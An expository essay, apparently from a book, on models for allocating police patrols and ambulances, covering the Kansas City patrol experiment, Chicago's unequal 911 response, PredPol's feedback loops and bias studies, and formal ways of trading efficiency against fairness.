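The police in Kansas City, Missouri, tested this assumption between October 1972 and September 1973. George Kelling and colleagues reported the results for the Police Foundation, a research organization, in 1974. The experiment divided fifteen beats into three groups of five. In the "reactive" beats, officers stopped routine patrol and entered only to answer calls. The "control" beats kept their usual single car. The "proactive" beats had two to three times the usual level of patrol.

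The researchers compared reported crime, victim surveys, fear of crime, satisfaction with the police and response times. They found few significant differences and no consistent pattern in favor of more patrol.

Larson objected that the reactive beats had never been without police, because cars still came in to answer calls, sometimes several at once with sirens on. Residents could easily have seen about as many police as before. Other critics pointed out that five beats in each group were too few to detect a moderate effect. These are strong objections to the conclusion that patrol has no effect on crime, but they don't refute the narrower finding that a department could double or remove routine driving around a whole beat without residents noticing much difference. Later trials that concentrated patrol on a few small, high-crime places did find some reductions in crime.

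The experiment also did not test fast response, since response times hardly differed between the groups. Chaiken wrote in 1975 that nobody could say with any certainty what would happen to crime or arrests if a city doubled or halved its patrol cars. For an allocation model, this meant that an officer's free time was valuable as a reserve, because it shortened the queue for the next caller, but its value as patrol was much less certain.

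### Chicago's unequal response

In October 2011, the Central Austin Neighborhood Association, a residents' group on Chicago's West Side, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois sued the city over slow police responses in Black and Latino neighborhoods. According to Courthouse News, they cited a newspaper report that these areas had more 911 calls per officer and longer waits.

From 2009 to 2011, Chicago police were unable to respond to 911 calls on 17 occasions in Town Hall, a mostly white police district, and on 885 in Chicago Lawn, where most residents are people of color, the ACLU of Illinois reported. These are counts, not rates, but call volume alone would explain the difference only if Chicago Lawn had 52 times as many calls as Town Hall. The ACLU of Illinois' *CANA v. City of Chicago* reports that in July 2013, residents of minority districts across the city waited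 about twice as long for the police to send an officer when life or property was in danger. That figure covers a single month and comes from one side of the case.

Part of the problem was a rule requiring dispatchers to send officers only from the district where the call originated. The Patrol Car Allocation Model assumes the same rule, which can lengthen waits. In the example with ten cars, letting all of them serve both districts would cut the average wait for a free car from 1.4 minutes to about 13 seconds, although some cars would have to drive farther.

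The plaintiffs relied on the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, which also covers unequal effects, so they did not have to prove discriminatory intent as they would have under the federal Constitution. The city replied that deployment was a "political question" for elected officials, not judges, to decide. Municipal Minute (2013) reported that Judge Neil Cohen agreed and dismissed the case in 2012, though he called it "well-intentioned and noble".

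In *Central Austin Neighborhood Ass'n v. City of Chicago* (2013), the Illinois Appellate Court reversed the dismissal. It said the city was primarily responsible for deciding how to deploy its officers, but courts could review the result. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of the ruling, the Act gave judges a standard for deciding whether the city's policies justified a disparity, and judges could order a remedy if the policies did not. This went much further than the federal judges in the New York fire cases had been willing to go.

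No court applied that standard to Chicago's deployment, because the parties settled in October 2021. The city promised to publish response times for each district every month and to include the principle of equitable response in any new staffing plan. It could produce response times for only about 60 percent of calls, and agreed to use its best efforts to reach 80 percent within three years. The settlement did not require the city to move any officers. Serethea Reid, one of the residents who brought the suit, said that "nothing really has changed about police response in Austin."

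The missing records may not be a random sample. If officers are less likely to log an arrival on a hectic night, the published averages will make the busiest districts look better than they are. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Sworn Chicago Police Department Members Assigned with Patrol Staffing Duties* (2024) found that even the question of how many officers are on patrol, and where and when, was "surprisingly difficult to answer precisely".

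### The 2026 staffing study

Chicago had commissioned earlier studies without acting on them. The city never released a 2016 study, and a police superintendent shelved one by the University of Chicago Crime Lab in 2022. The Crime Lab found fewer officers on the street on Friday and Saturday nights, when shootings were most frequent, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Police Leaders Must Change How Officers Are Deployed in ‘High-Demand’ Areas*.

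A federal court order on police reform required the Chicago Police Department's *Workforce Allocation Study*, which Matrix Consulting Group carried out. The department published a summary in February 2026 and the full study that spring. The study found that staffing was fairly even across districts but workload was not. Its main measure was "proactive time", the part of a shift when an officer is not answering calls. Matrix set a target of 40 percent and estimated that the city would need 270 more patrol officers to reach it in every district without taking officers from any of them.

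Most of the 270 come from the last condition, under which Matrix treated each district's present allocation as a minimum. The department as a whole was already at about 40 percent, so moving officers from districts above the target to those below it would have closed much of the gap. WTTW News describes fierce opposition to moving officers from the North Side or downtown to the South and West Sides, which makes Matrix's choice politically understandable. But it means the underserved districts must wait for money to hire new officers instead of receiving existing ones from other districts.

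The Chicago Police Department reported that it needed about 120 more officers overall, after transferring some desk jobs to civilians. ILJP (2026), an advocacy group, replied that the city could meet this need by filling vacancies it had already funded. The department acknowledged that the study had counted only filled positions, which supports the objection. It also stressed that the recommendations "are not mandates".

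Like a workload formula, a target for proactive time does not equalize waits. Two districts can both reach 40 percent proactive time and still have very different waits because one is larger or has more cars. The summary did not explain why 40 percent was the right figure, and a target based on calls does not measure how serious they are. Some of the most violent districts counted as overstaffed and some safe, affluent ones as understaffed, according to a news report quoted in *Overstaffed?* (2026), a post on Second City Cop, an anonymous blog about the Chicago police.

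### Patrolled but waiting

Someone who thinks patrol prevents violence would find it absurd to call a violent district overstaffed, but someone who thinks such districts already have too many police on the street could find it reasonable. They disagree partly because "more police" can mean faster responses to calls or more officers looking for crime, and a district can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

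If a city deploys crime-directed patrols separately from the cars that answer calls, it can easily overlook a shortage of those cars. *An Algorithm for Deploying a Crime Directed (Tactical) Patrol Force* (1978) presents a model that divides crime-directed units among high-crime areas to maximize the weighted chance of intercepting a crime. The weights are partly subjective, according to the abstract, and the objective does not account for a shortage of cars to answer calls.

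Suppose the quiet district in the earlier example has 50 miles of street and two cars that answer calls and otherwise patrol at 10 miles an hour. One car is free on average, so police pass any given point about once every five hours. The city then adds five tactical cars that patrol all day at the same speed but take no calls. Police now pass every 50 minutes, but a third of callers still find no car free, and the average wait is still ten minutes.

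In Chicago, the federal court order followed a 2017 investigation that found officers routinely violated the constitutional rights of Black and Latino residents, the same groups whose neighborhoods waited longest for help. The finding shows that residents had harmful contact with the police despite a shortage of officers to answer calls, though it does not measure how many patrols each neighborhood had. The order requires the department to assign officers consistently to one area instead of moving them around the city in response to crime.

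The 40 percent target does not specify how officers would use the time. The department describes it as time for community engagement, problem solving and crime prevention, which could include residents' meetings or traffic stops. Under the full study's proposals, the department would add 70 officers to the Near West District and group it with the two districts that cover the rest of downtown, according to *Chicago Police Deployment Study Calls for More Officers, Increased Civilian Staffing*. Larry Snelling, the police superintendent, said the grouping would allow a focus on business corridors. A resident who has waited hours for the police might welcome more officers to answer calls and still want a say in what they do between calls.

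## Crime prediction and where police are sent

Since 2011 some police departments have used software to choose where officers go between calls. The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of work by professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, who adapted a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. While the older hazard formulas divided officers among whole precincts, PredPol selected 500-by-500-foot boxes, about the size of a city block, and changed them daily.

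### The aftershock model and its objective

The model assumes that a place where a crime has just occurred is likely to have another one soon. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the predicted crime rate in a box at time t as

λ(t) = μ + θωe^(−ω(t − t₁)) + θωe^(−ω(t − t₂)) + …

Here μ is the box's background rate, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of past crimes there. Each crime immediately raises the rate by θω, and ω controls how fast the increase fades. In total, each crime leads to an average of θ more.

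Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary triples the predicted rate to 0.03, and half of the increase is gone after a week. A box with a background rate of 0.025 and no recent burglaries would rank below the first box for almost three days and above it after that.

For each shift the program flags the boxes with the highest rates. In the notation of the ambulance models, it solves

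maximize λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + … + λₙzₙ

subject to z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ = K

where zᵢ is 1 if the program flags box i and 0 if it does not, and K is the number of boxes that officers can patrol. The rates come only from crimes on record, so the objective is to patrol the places where the police will probably record the most crime.

The program uses predicted crime as a proxy for the crime a patrol would prevent, so it can select the wrong box. Suppose it predicts ten crimes a month in one box, where a patrol would prevent one in twenty, and six in another, where a patrol would prevent one in five. The program selects the first box, where a patrol would prevent 0.5 crimes a month, over the second, where it would prevent 1.2.

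The department must also choose which crimes to count. By 2019 Los Angeles used PredPol only for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles. On a street where few people own cars but many fear assault, residents would benefit little even if every prediction were correct.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Police records depend on where the police have looked as well as on where crimes occur. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, measured the difference between recorded and actual drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics.

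Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas with about 200 times as many arrests as places outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups.

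In a second test, they assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted places rose further and further above its predictions for the rest of the city. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the test shows that a feedback loop is possible but does not measure how strong one would be in a real city.

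A common objection to Lum and Isaac's Oakland study was that PredPol does not predict drug crime and uses crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac replied that the Oakland records also included reports that had not led to an arrest. They said they chose drug crime because they could compare the police records with the health survey. They added that all police data vary with police attention and with residents' willingness to report.

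The share of crimes that reach police records surely varies much more for some crimes than for others. People rarely call the police about their own drug use, while someone whose car has been stolen usually needs a police report for the insurance claim. The Oakland study is therefore strong evidence against using police records to predict drug crime, but much weaker evidence against using them to predict car theft.

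### One officer and two areas

Ensign and colleagues explained the feedback loop with a simpler model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colors, one for each area, and each ball represents a crime on record. Every day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, goes to the area of that color and puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
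3. After discovering a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same color.

The officer learns nothing that day about the other area. If the two areas have the same crime rate, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls, so the records never show that the rates are equal. With one ball of each color at the start, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because of past patrols, A's final share will probably be between 50 and 70 percent.

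Now suppose the crime rate is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. If B has a share x of the balls, its expected share of the new ones is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

B's share of the new balls is always more than x. When x is 50 percent, B gets 52.4 percent of the new balls, and when x is 60 percent, it gets 62.3 percent. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will eventually go only to B.

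The urn can take a very long time to approach its final state. If it starts with ten balls of each color and follows its average path, B's share reaches 60 percent after about 1,400 discovered crimes, which would take 37 years at these rates. Reaching 90 percent would take hundreds of billions of discovered crimes.

The loop runs much faster when crime rates differ more between areas and the program discards old data, because recent records, which reflect recent patrols, then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use, and gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. An accurate program would have split patrols 57 to 43 between the two areas. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the first area.

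Whether that is a mistake depends on the objective. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which is service by need. PredPol's objective is to patrol the places with the most predicted crime, and an officer with perfect knowledge who followed it would also go to B every day. That officer would discover 11 crimes in 100 days, compared with about 10.5 under a proportional split. Area A would lose all its patrols, and police would discover about half a crime more every 100 days.

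The loop can also fail by PredPol's own standard. Suppose B has more crime, but A has more recorded crime because of past patrols. If the officer always goes to the area with more recorded crime, and the records include only crime that officers discover on patrol, the officer never visits B or learns that it has more crime.

### What reported crime changes

Residents of both areas can report crimes wherever the officer goes. Let a and b be the true crime rates in A and B, and w the weight of discovered crime in the data. If officers discover crime and residents report it at the true rates, A's share of patrols, x, settles where it equals A's share of the incoming records:

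x = (wax + (1 − w)a) / (wax + wb(1 − x) + (1 − w)(a + b))

Solving this for the two examples gives the following long-run shares of patrols for the area with more crime.

| Areas | Reported crime only (the correct share) | Half discovered | 90% discovered | Discovered crime only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 10% and 11% | 52% | 54% | 62% | 100% |
| The two Oakland areas | 57% | 60% | 78% | 100% |

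Ensign and colleagues emphasize that including reported crime cannot completely remove the distortion. But when it makes up half of the data, the error in these examples is only one to three percentage points. PredPol did worse in their simulations: its predictions were noisy and remained prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes. Excluding discovered crime altogether is a good way for a vendor to address this particular problem.

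It does not correct for uneven reporting. If two areas have equal crime, but residents report 60 percent of it in one and 30 percent in the other, the first area will get twice the patrols. The direction of this error is hard to guess. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), victims reported less than half of violent and property crimes in the United States in 2022, and an earlier federal study found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. A poor neighborhood could therefore get extra patrols because its residents call the police more often, or too few because they have given up on the police.

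If patrols deter crime, allocating officers by reported crime can also produce the opposite loop, in which an area loses officers because they reduced crime there. Chaiken had noticed this effect in workload formulas.

### Correcting for past patrols

If an officer spends 90 percent of days in area A and the rest in area B, about 90 percent of discovered crimes will come from A even when the areas are identical. To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes from each area with a probability equal to its share of patrols. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and discovers a crime on 10 percent of days in each, which gives about 90 crimes from A and 10 from B. Discarding 90 percent of the crimes from A and 10 percent of those from B leaves about nine from each.

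A department could apply this correction without seeing the vendor's code, because it changes only the input. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in 300 runs of a simulated year, and the predictions fluctuated around the correct split.

The method discards 82 of the 100 records in this example and does not correct for uneven reporting. It also requires an accurate log of where officers went, which Los Angeles turned out not to have.

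### The Los Angeles field trial

Three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested the algorithm between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol when they had spare time on shift. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a police analyst chose that day's boxes, and the officers did not know which had chosen them.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) report that, at average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 percent when police used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 percent when they used the analysts' maps. They concede that these estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Yet in their introduction they cite the same experiment as evidence that the algorithm doubled the amount of crime prevented.

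Their main question was whether the algorithm changed who got arrested. These are the arrests inside the boxes, added up across the three divisions.

| People arrested | Analysts' boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Latino | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| White | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

Within each division, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic shares of arrests between patrol boxes chosen by an algorithm and those chosen by analysts. The algorithm's boxes had roughly twice as many arrests, but also at least about twice as much crime. Arrests per crime were lower in the algorithm's boxes in one division and about the same in the other two.

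They also found no ethnic difference in arrests across whole divisions, but this is weak evidence. Only about 6 percent of arrests on the algorithm's days were made inside its boxes, so even a strong bias there would hardly have changed the division's totals. The comparison of boxes is more relevant, but it covered only about 500 arrests, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

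The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had biases of their own, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no data on stops that did not end in arrest. The two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions for less than a year, so any feedback loop in the crime records would probably have affected both. The trial supports only the narrow claim that using reported property crime to choose boxes did not detectably change the ethnic mix of arrests. Brantingham and colleagues, who include founders of PredPol, largely agree with Lum and Isaac that pessimism may be warranted if a program uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

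### Daily use in Los Angeles

The department later made PredPol available throughout the city. In 2018 officers spent 28,264 hours in its boxes, 41 percent more than the year before, while vehicle crime fell by 3 percent, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

The inspector general did not credit PredPol with the decrease, partly because the department had two incompatible records of where its officers had been. One relied on codes that officers entered by hand, and the other on vehicle location data. For the Devonshire area, the codes showed 3,877 hours and the location data showed 901. For the Harbor area, the codes showed 9 hours and the location data showed 373.

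The location data for January 2019 included 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74 percent of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving past. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police facility. The inspector general concluded that PredPol's impact on communities was probably limited. That conclusion is reasonable for most boxes, but visits that brief were also unlikely to prevent much crime.

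A second program, LASER, sent patrols to zones that commanders had approved. The inspector general compared changes in violent crime inside and outside the zones in 13 areas. The zones did better in seven areas and the same or worse in six, which is about what one would expect if the program had no effect.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition also objected to the data, arguing that both programs relied on information police had gathered through racial profiling, Courthouse News reported. The department stopped using PredPol in April 2020. In a memo that BuzzFeed News reported on, Police Chief Michel Moore attributed the decision to the city's financial crisis during the pandemic, not to the activists' concerns. Los Angeles therefore dropped the program without deciding whether it had worked or whether its objective was fair.

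### Where the predictions fell

Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021) describes the first independent study of predictions that PredPol had actually issued. Journalists found the data on an unsecured server and analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties.

The journalists ranked small census areas by the number of predictions in each. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas with no predictions or fewer than the median. The same was true of Black residents in four jurisdictions and Latino residents in seven. In 27 jurisdictions, low-income households made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas than of the jurisdiction as a whole.

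These figures show who would have had more police nearby if departments had followed the predictions. The journalists had no independent measure of crime, so they could not show that the predictions were wrong. In the 11 departments that supplied data, arrest rates were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day, which suggests that many departments did not follow the predictions closely.

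In a study of Indianapolis, researchers led by one of PredPol's founders found that if the city had used the software, Latino residents would have had two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and its chief executive said the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods" where people were most often victims.

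That is a serious argument for service by need, but it treats every patrol as protection. PredPol's objective, like those of the older patrol models, leaves out the harm that policing can do, so the company could not have settled the disagreement by improving its predictions.

### How often the predictions matched a crime

The Markup tested the software's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. It examined 23,631 predictions from 2018 for boxes that officers had not visited, since a visit might have deterred the crime. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5 percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported during the same shift. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

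Some of this failure was unavoidable, because Plainfield received about 80 predictions a day but never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in a day. Even if the program had predicted every crime, with each correct prediction matching a different one, most of its predictions would still have been wrong. The highest-ranked box in a city can also have a predicted rate of only a few crimes per hundred days. A better test would compare the program's boxes with boxes chosen by officers or at random, but The Markup did not report one.

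More than 99 percent of the predictions would have sent an officer to a place where no matching report followed, and the model's objective includes no penalty for those visits. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that sending police somewhere can itself cause harm.

Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the PredPol software, which cost $20,500 in its first year. Captain David Guarino thought the money could have gone to a mentoring program for young people. Newark, also in New Jersey, used a crime analysis that included land use and found that many assaults took place in vacant lots. Community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces, and a housing organization used the data to decide where to build. PredPol could not recommend either measure, because its model only covered where to send patrols.

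### An equal chance of being caught

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, proposed a different objective. Two people who commit the same crime in different districts should have about the same chance of being caught. The department maximizes the expected number of offenders it catches, subject to

|fᵢ − fⱼ| ≤ α, for every pair of districts i and j

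Here fᵢ is the expected chance that police catch an offender in district i, and α is the largest gap in that chance between districts that the department will accept. If α is 0, the chances must be equal, and if α is 1, there is no constraint.

The allocation that gives offenders in every area the same chance of being caught depends on how officers find them. Elzayn and colleagues consider two extremes. If officers stop people at random, the chance of being caught equals the number of officers divided by the number of residents, so equal chances require the same number of officers per resident in every area, whatever the crime rates. If officers can go straight to offenders, equal chances require roughly the same number of officers per crime.

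Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents. One has 40 offenders on a given day and the other has 10, and the city has ten officers who can each stop one person. If they stop people at random, the city catches the most offenders by sending all ten officers to the first district, for an average of 0.04 a day. Sending five to each district gives every offender the same chance of being caught but lowers the average to 0.025, a drop of more than a third. If officers always find an offender, sending eight to the first district and two to the second gives every offender a 20 percent chance of being caught, and the city still catches ten.

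Elzayn and colleagues tested the second, more optimistic case on crimes that the Philadelphia police recorded between 2006 and 2016, which averaged 564 a day across 21 districts. The city could limit the gap between districts to four percentage points with 400 officers, or ten points with 50, without catching fewer offenders.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds. Fifty officers can catch at most 9 percent of the 564 offenders if each catches one, so a ten-point limit could allow a district to have no police. The four-point limit with 400 officers is a real constraint, since they could catch about 70 percent. But the small loss from imposing a limit depends on assuming that officers never stop the wrong person.

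The method also handles the feedback loop differently from Ensign and colleagues. If ten officers catch ten offenders, the department knows only that there were at least ten. The algorithm accounts for this when it estimates each district's crime rate, then uses the estimates to make the next allocation. It converges on the best fair allocation if the daily number of crimes follows a known statistical pattern. In simulation, it had come close but not fully converged after 2,000 rounds, which is more than five years if each round is a day.

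Elzayn and colleagues call their standard a minimal definition of fairness because it does not cover people who have committed no crime. Those people could suffer most of the harm from a wrong assumption. If the city in the example sends eight officers to one district and two to the other, but the officers actually stop people at random, residents of the first district are four times as likely to be stopped, and nearly everyone stopped is innocent.

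### Vendors, governments and new evidence

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company that had bought PredPol's rival HunchLab in 2018, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to Resource Router. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. By then Geolitica was already selling cheaper versions that displayed past patrols and let departments choose their own boxes. San Ramon, California, bought one without automated predictions. Police who choose the places themselves may draw on the same records without publishing a formula that anyone can test.

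Some American cities banned predictive policing, including Santa Cruz, California, in 2020. Elsewhere, the predictions are now about people instead of places. In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units were analyzing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who then pulled over drivers they did not suspect of any specific crime.

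British police forces commonly try to predict where crime will occur. In its February 2025 report *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International UK said that almost three quarters of police forces used technology to try to predict crime, and it has since campaigned for a ban. It counted at least 33 forces that had used such systems, 32 of them for geographic prediction or profiling, according to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*. The count covers different kinds of tools, so it does not show how many forces send patrols to whatever locations a program selects.

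The British government, by contrast, announced plans in August 2025 for an AI-based map that would forecast crime across England and Wales by 2030, using data from police, councils and social services. The council and social services data could reduce the reliance on police records, but they are also biased, because families that depend on public services leave more records than families that pay for private help.

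*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) includes hotspot maps and a West Midlands model of knife crime among the systems for discussion. It lists efficient use of officers as a benefit, and feedback loops and uneven increases in stop and search as risks. It also points out that a prediction reduces crime only if the police response to it works.

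*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used Baltimore's crime records from 2019 and 2020 to simulate 300 days of patrols, comparing PredPol with conventional hotspot maps. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. With all crime records included, patrols mostly concentrated in white neighborhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland. Although the study simulated only one city, this result is a good reason for a department to test a program on its own records before assuming which neighborhoods will get too many patrols.

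## Putting efficiency and equity into the objective openly

A planner can write a fairness aim into the equations, as Elzayn and colleagues did with their limit on unequal chances of being caught. Operations researchers have developed several other ways to do this. Most have the planner set a number, which is easier to interpret in some methods than in others.

### Ways to state the trade-off

Suppose a region can pay for 100 extra hours of ambulance time a week and must divide them between two districts with equal populations. Each hour lets crews reach four more patients in time if it goes to the dense district, but only one more if it goes to the sparse district. Sending every hour to the dense district helps 400 patients. If the region instead helps the same number of patients in each district, it can help at most 80 in each.

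A weighted sum combines the two aims in one score, where λ is a number between 0 and 1:

(1 − λ) × total benefit + λ × fairness measure

Chen and Hooker (2020) point out in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that λ is hard to interpret, especially when the fairness measure has different units from the benefit. With a weighted sum, a small change in λ can also move the allocation from one extreme to the other, skipping the compromises between them. If the fairness measure is the number of patients helped in the worse-off district, any λ below 0.75 sends all 100 hours to the dense district, while any λ above 0.75 helps 80 patients in each district.

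The planner can instead put a limit on one aim and optimize the other, as Church and ReVelle did with their outer distance limit. If the plan must help at least 50 patients in the sparse district, the best plan helps 50 there and 200 in the dense district. People can argue about a minimum of 50 patients much more easily than about a λ of 0.75. Repeating the calculation with different limits traces a frontier, the set of plans that cannot do better on one aim without doing worse on the other.

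*Improving Quality of Service in EMS Systems by Reducing Disparities* (Chanta, 2011) used this method to place ambulances in a semi-rural county. Because no measure of fairness was generally accepted, Chanta tried three: the longest distance from an uncovered area to an open station, the number of uncovered rural areas, and the number of uncovered areas of any kind. The first measure left uncovered areas closer to a station on average, while the second produced more plans to choose from.

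Giving priority to the worst off means maximizing the smallest benefit, which gives 80 patients in each district. Only the smallest benefit counts under this rule, so a plan in which three villages wait 30, 28 and 12 minutes ties with one in which they wait 30, 15 and 12. Chen and Hooker prefer an extended version that improves the smallest benefit first, then the second smallest, and so on. Under that version, the second plan is better.

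The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how far apart the benefits are:

G = (sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all pairs of groups) / (n × total benefit)

Here uᵢ is the benefit to group i and n is the number of groups. Complete equality scores 0, whether a plan helps 10 patients in each district or 80. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) notes that a plan in which no patient gets a kidney also scores 0. A planner should therefore never minimize the Gini coefficient without some requirement on the total benefit.

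Envy measures compare areas in pairs. An area's envy of another is the amount by which its own service is worse, or zero if its service is as good or better. Without weights, total envy is the numerator of the Gini formula. Chanta weighted each area's envy by its share of demand, so the measure favors a busy suburb over a village with a few calls a year. In a test with data from Hanover County, Virginia, Chanta also measured envy by patients' chances of survival, and that version saved more lives than several common location models. A model that maximized survivors directly would by definition save at least as many, but the result shows that an equity objective can save more lives than a poorly chosen efficiency objective.

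### Alpha-fairness with two districts

Alpha-fairness covers the whole range from the highest total to priority for the worst off with one parameter, α:

maximize (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α), if α is not 1

maximize log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ, if α is 1

When α is 0, the objective is the total benefit. As α grows, the objective gives more weight to an extra unit of benefit for a group that has little. Rider's trade-off parameter worked similarly for fire engines' travel times, except that its lowest setting gave the most equality.

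In the ambulance example, the best plan helps 4^(1/α) times as many patients in the dense district as in the sparse one.

| α | Hours in dense and sparse | Patients helped in dense and sparse | Total | Loss from highest total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 0 | 400 and 0 | 400 | 0% | 0.50 |
| ½ | 80 and 20 | 320 and 20 | 340 | 15% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 200 and 50 | 250 | 37.5% | 0.30 |
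| 2 | 33 and 67 | 133 and 67 | 200 | 50% | 0.17 |
| No limit | 20 and 80 | 80 and 80 | 160 | 60% | 0 |

Here an α of 1 produces equal resources, and a very large α produces equal service. Setting α therefore involves choosing between two meanings of equity, although the parameter's name suggests that it only makes a plan more or less fair.

Chen and Hooker object that α has no apparent meaning outside the formula. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) also objects that the right value is often not apparent beforehand. One partial answer is to translate α into an exchange rate. Chen and Hooker calculate that one more unit of benefit for a worse-off group i makes up for losing (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units in a better-off group j. If 200 patients are helped in the dense district and 50 in the sparse one, helping one more in the sparse district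 makes up for helping four fewer in the dense one when α is 1, and sixteen fewer when α is 2. A council member may well have a view on whether sixteen is too many. However, the rate depends on how unequal the districts are, so accepting it at 200 and 50 does not mean accepting it in every case.

The result also depends on how the planner divides people into groups. If the planner splits the dense district into two areas and leaves α at 1, each of the three areas gets a third of the hours, and the people in the original dense district get 67 hours instead of 50. Weighting each area by its population prevents this, but the planner could overlook the need for it.

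Chen and Hooker developed an alternative whose parameter, Δ, has the same units as the benefit. Groups within Δ of the lowest benefit get priority, and beyond that the model maximizes the total benefit. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, agrees that Δ may be interpretable in practice in a way that α is not. It is easier to ask which districts are badly enough off to come first than to ask what exponent to use.

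### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, gave a name to the loss in the fifth column of the table:

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair plan) / highest possible total

Equality greatly reduces efficiency when the people with the least also take the most resources to help. If an hour helps k patients in the dense district for every one in the sparse district, complete equality reduces the total number of patients helped by (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the maximum. That is 60 percent when k is 4, but only 9 percent when k is 1.2.

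The loss in total benefit can also rise with the number of groups. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), a follow-up by the same three researchers, shows that in the worst case, the share of the highest total that remains with n groups shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). With four times as many groups, that share falls by half if α is 1, and by almost three quarters if α is very large. A real city may be nowhere near this worst case. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites an earlier result in which, under restrictive assumptions, giving priority to the worst off came close to the highest total when benefits were random.

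The two-district example also overstates how much efficiency is lost by making the service more equal, because it assumes that the hundredth ambulance hour in the dense district helps as many people as the first. Each ambulance added in one place helps fewer additional people than the one before.

Another reason not to treat the efficient plan as the natural starting point is that the people who lose from it may be able to block it. Bertsimas and colleagues describe proposals that could have greatly reduced the total cost of flight delays, but most were never adopted. The ostensible reason was that the proposals ignored fairness and might have left some airlines worse off. If an efficient plan is blocked, its high total is not achieved, and a fairer plan may deliver more.

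### The Bochum ambulance study

*Fairness or efficiency* (2022) measured the trade-off between efficiency and fairness for a German ambulance provider. Maximizing coverage favors city centres over suburbs, so the researchers extended existing location models with two fairness aims, raising coverage in the least-covered area and reducing the Gini coefficient of coverage across areas. They found the frontier between efficiency and fairness by holding one at a required level while optimizing the other, then repeating this at different levels.

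They found that the provider could greatly improve fairness by giving up a little coverage, and that the conflict between the two was milder than people generally assume. The trade-off in Vestfold was similarly mild.

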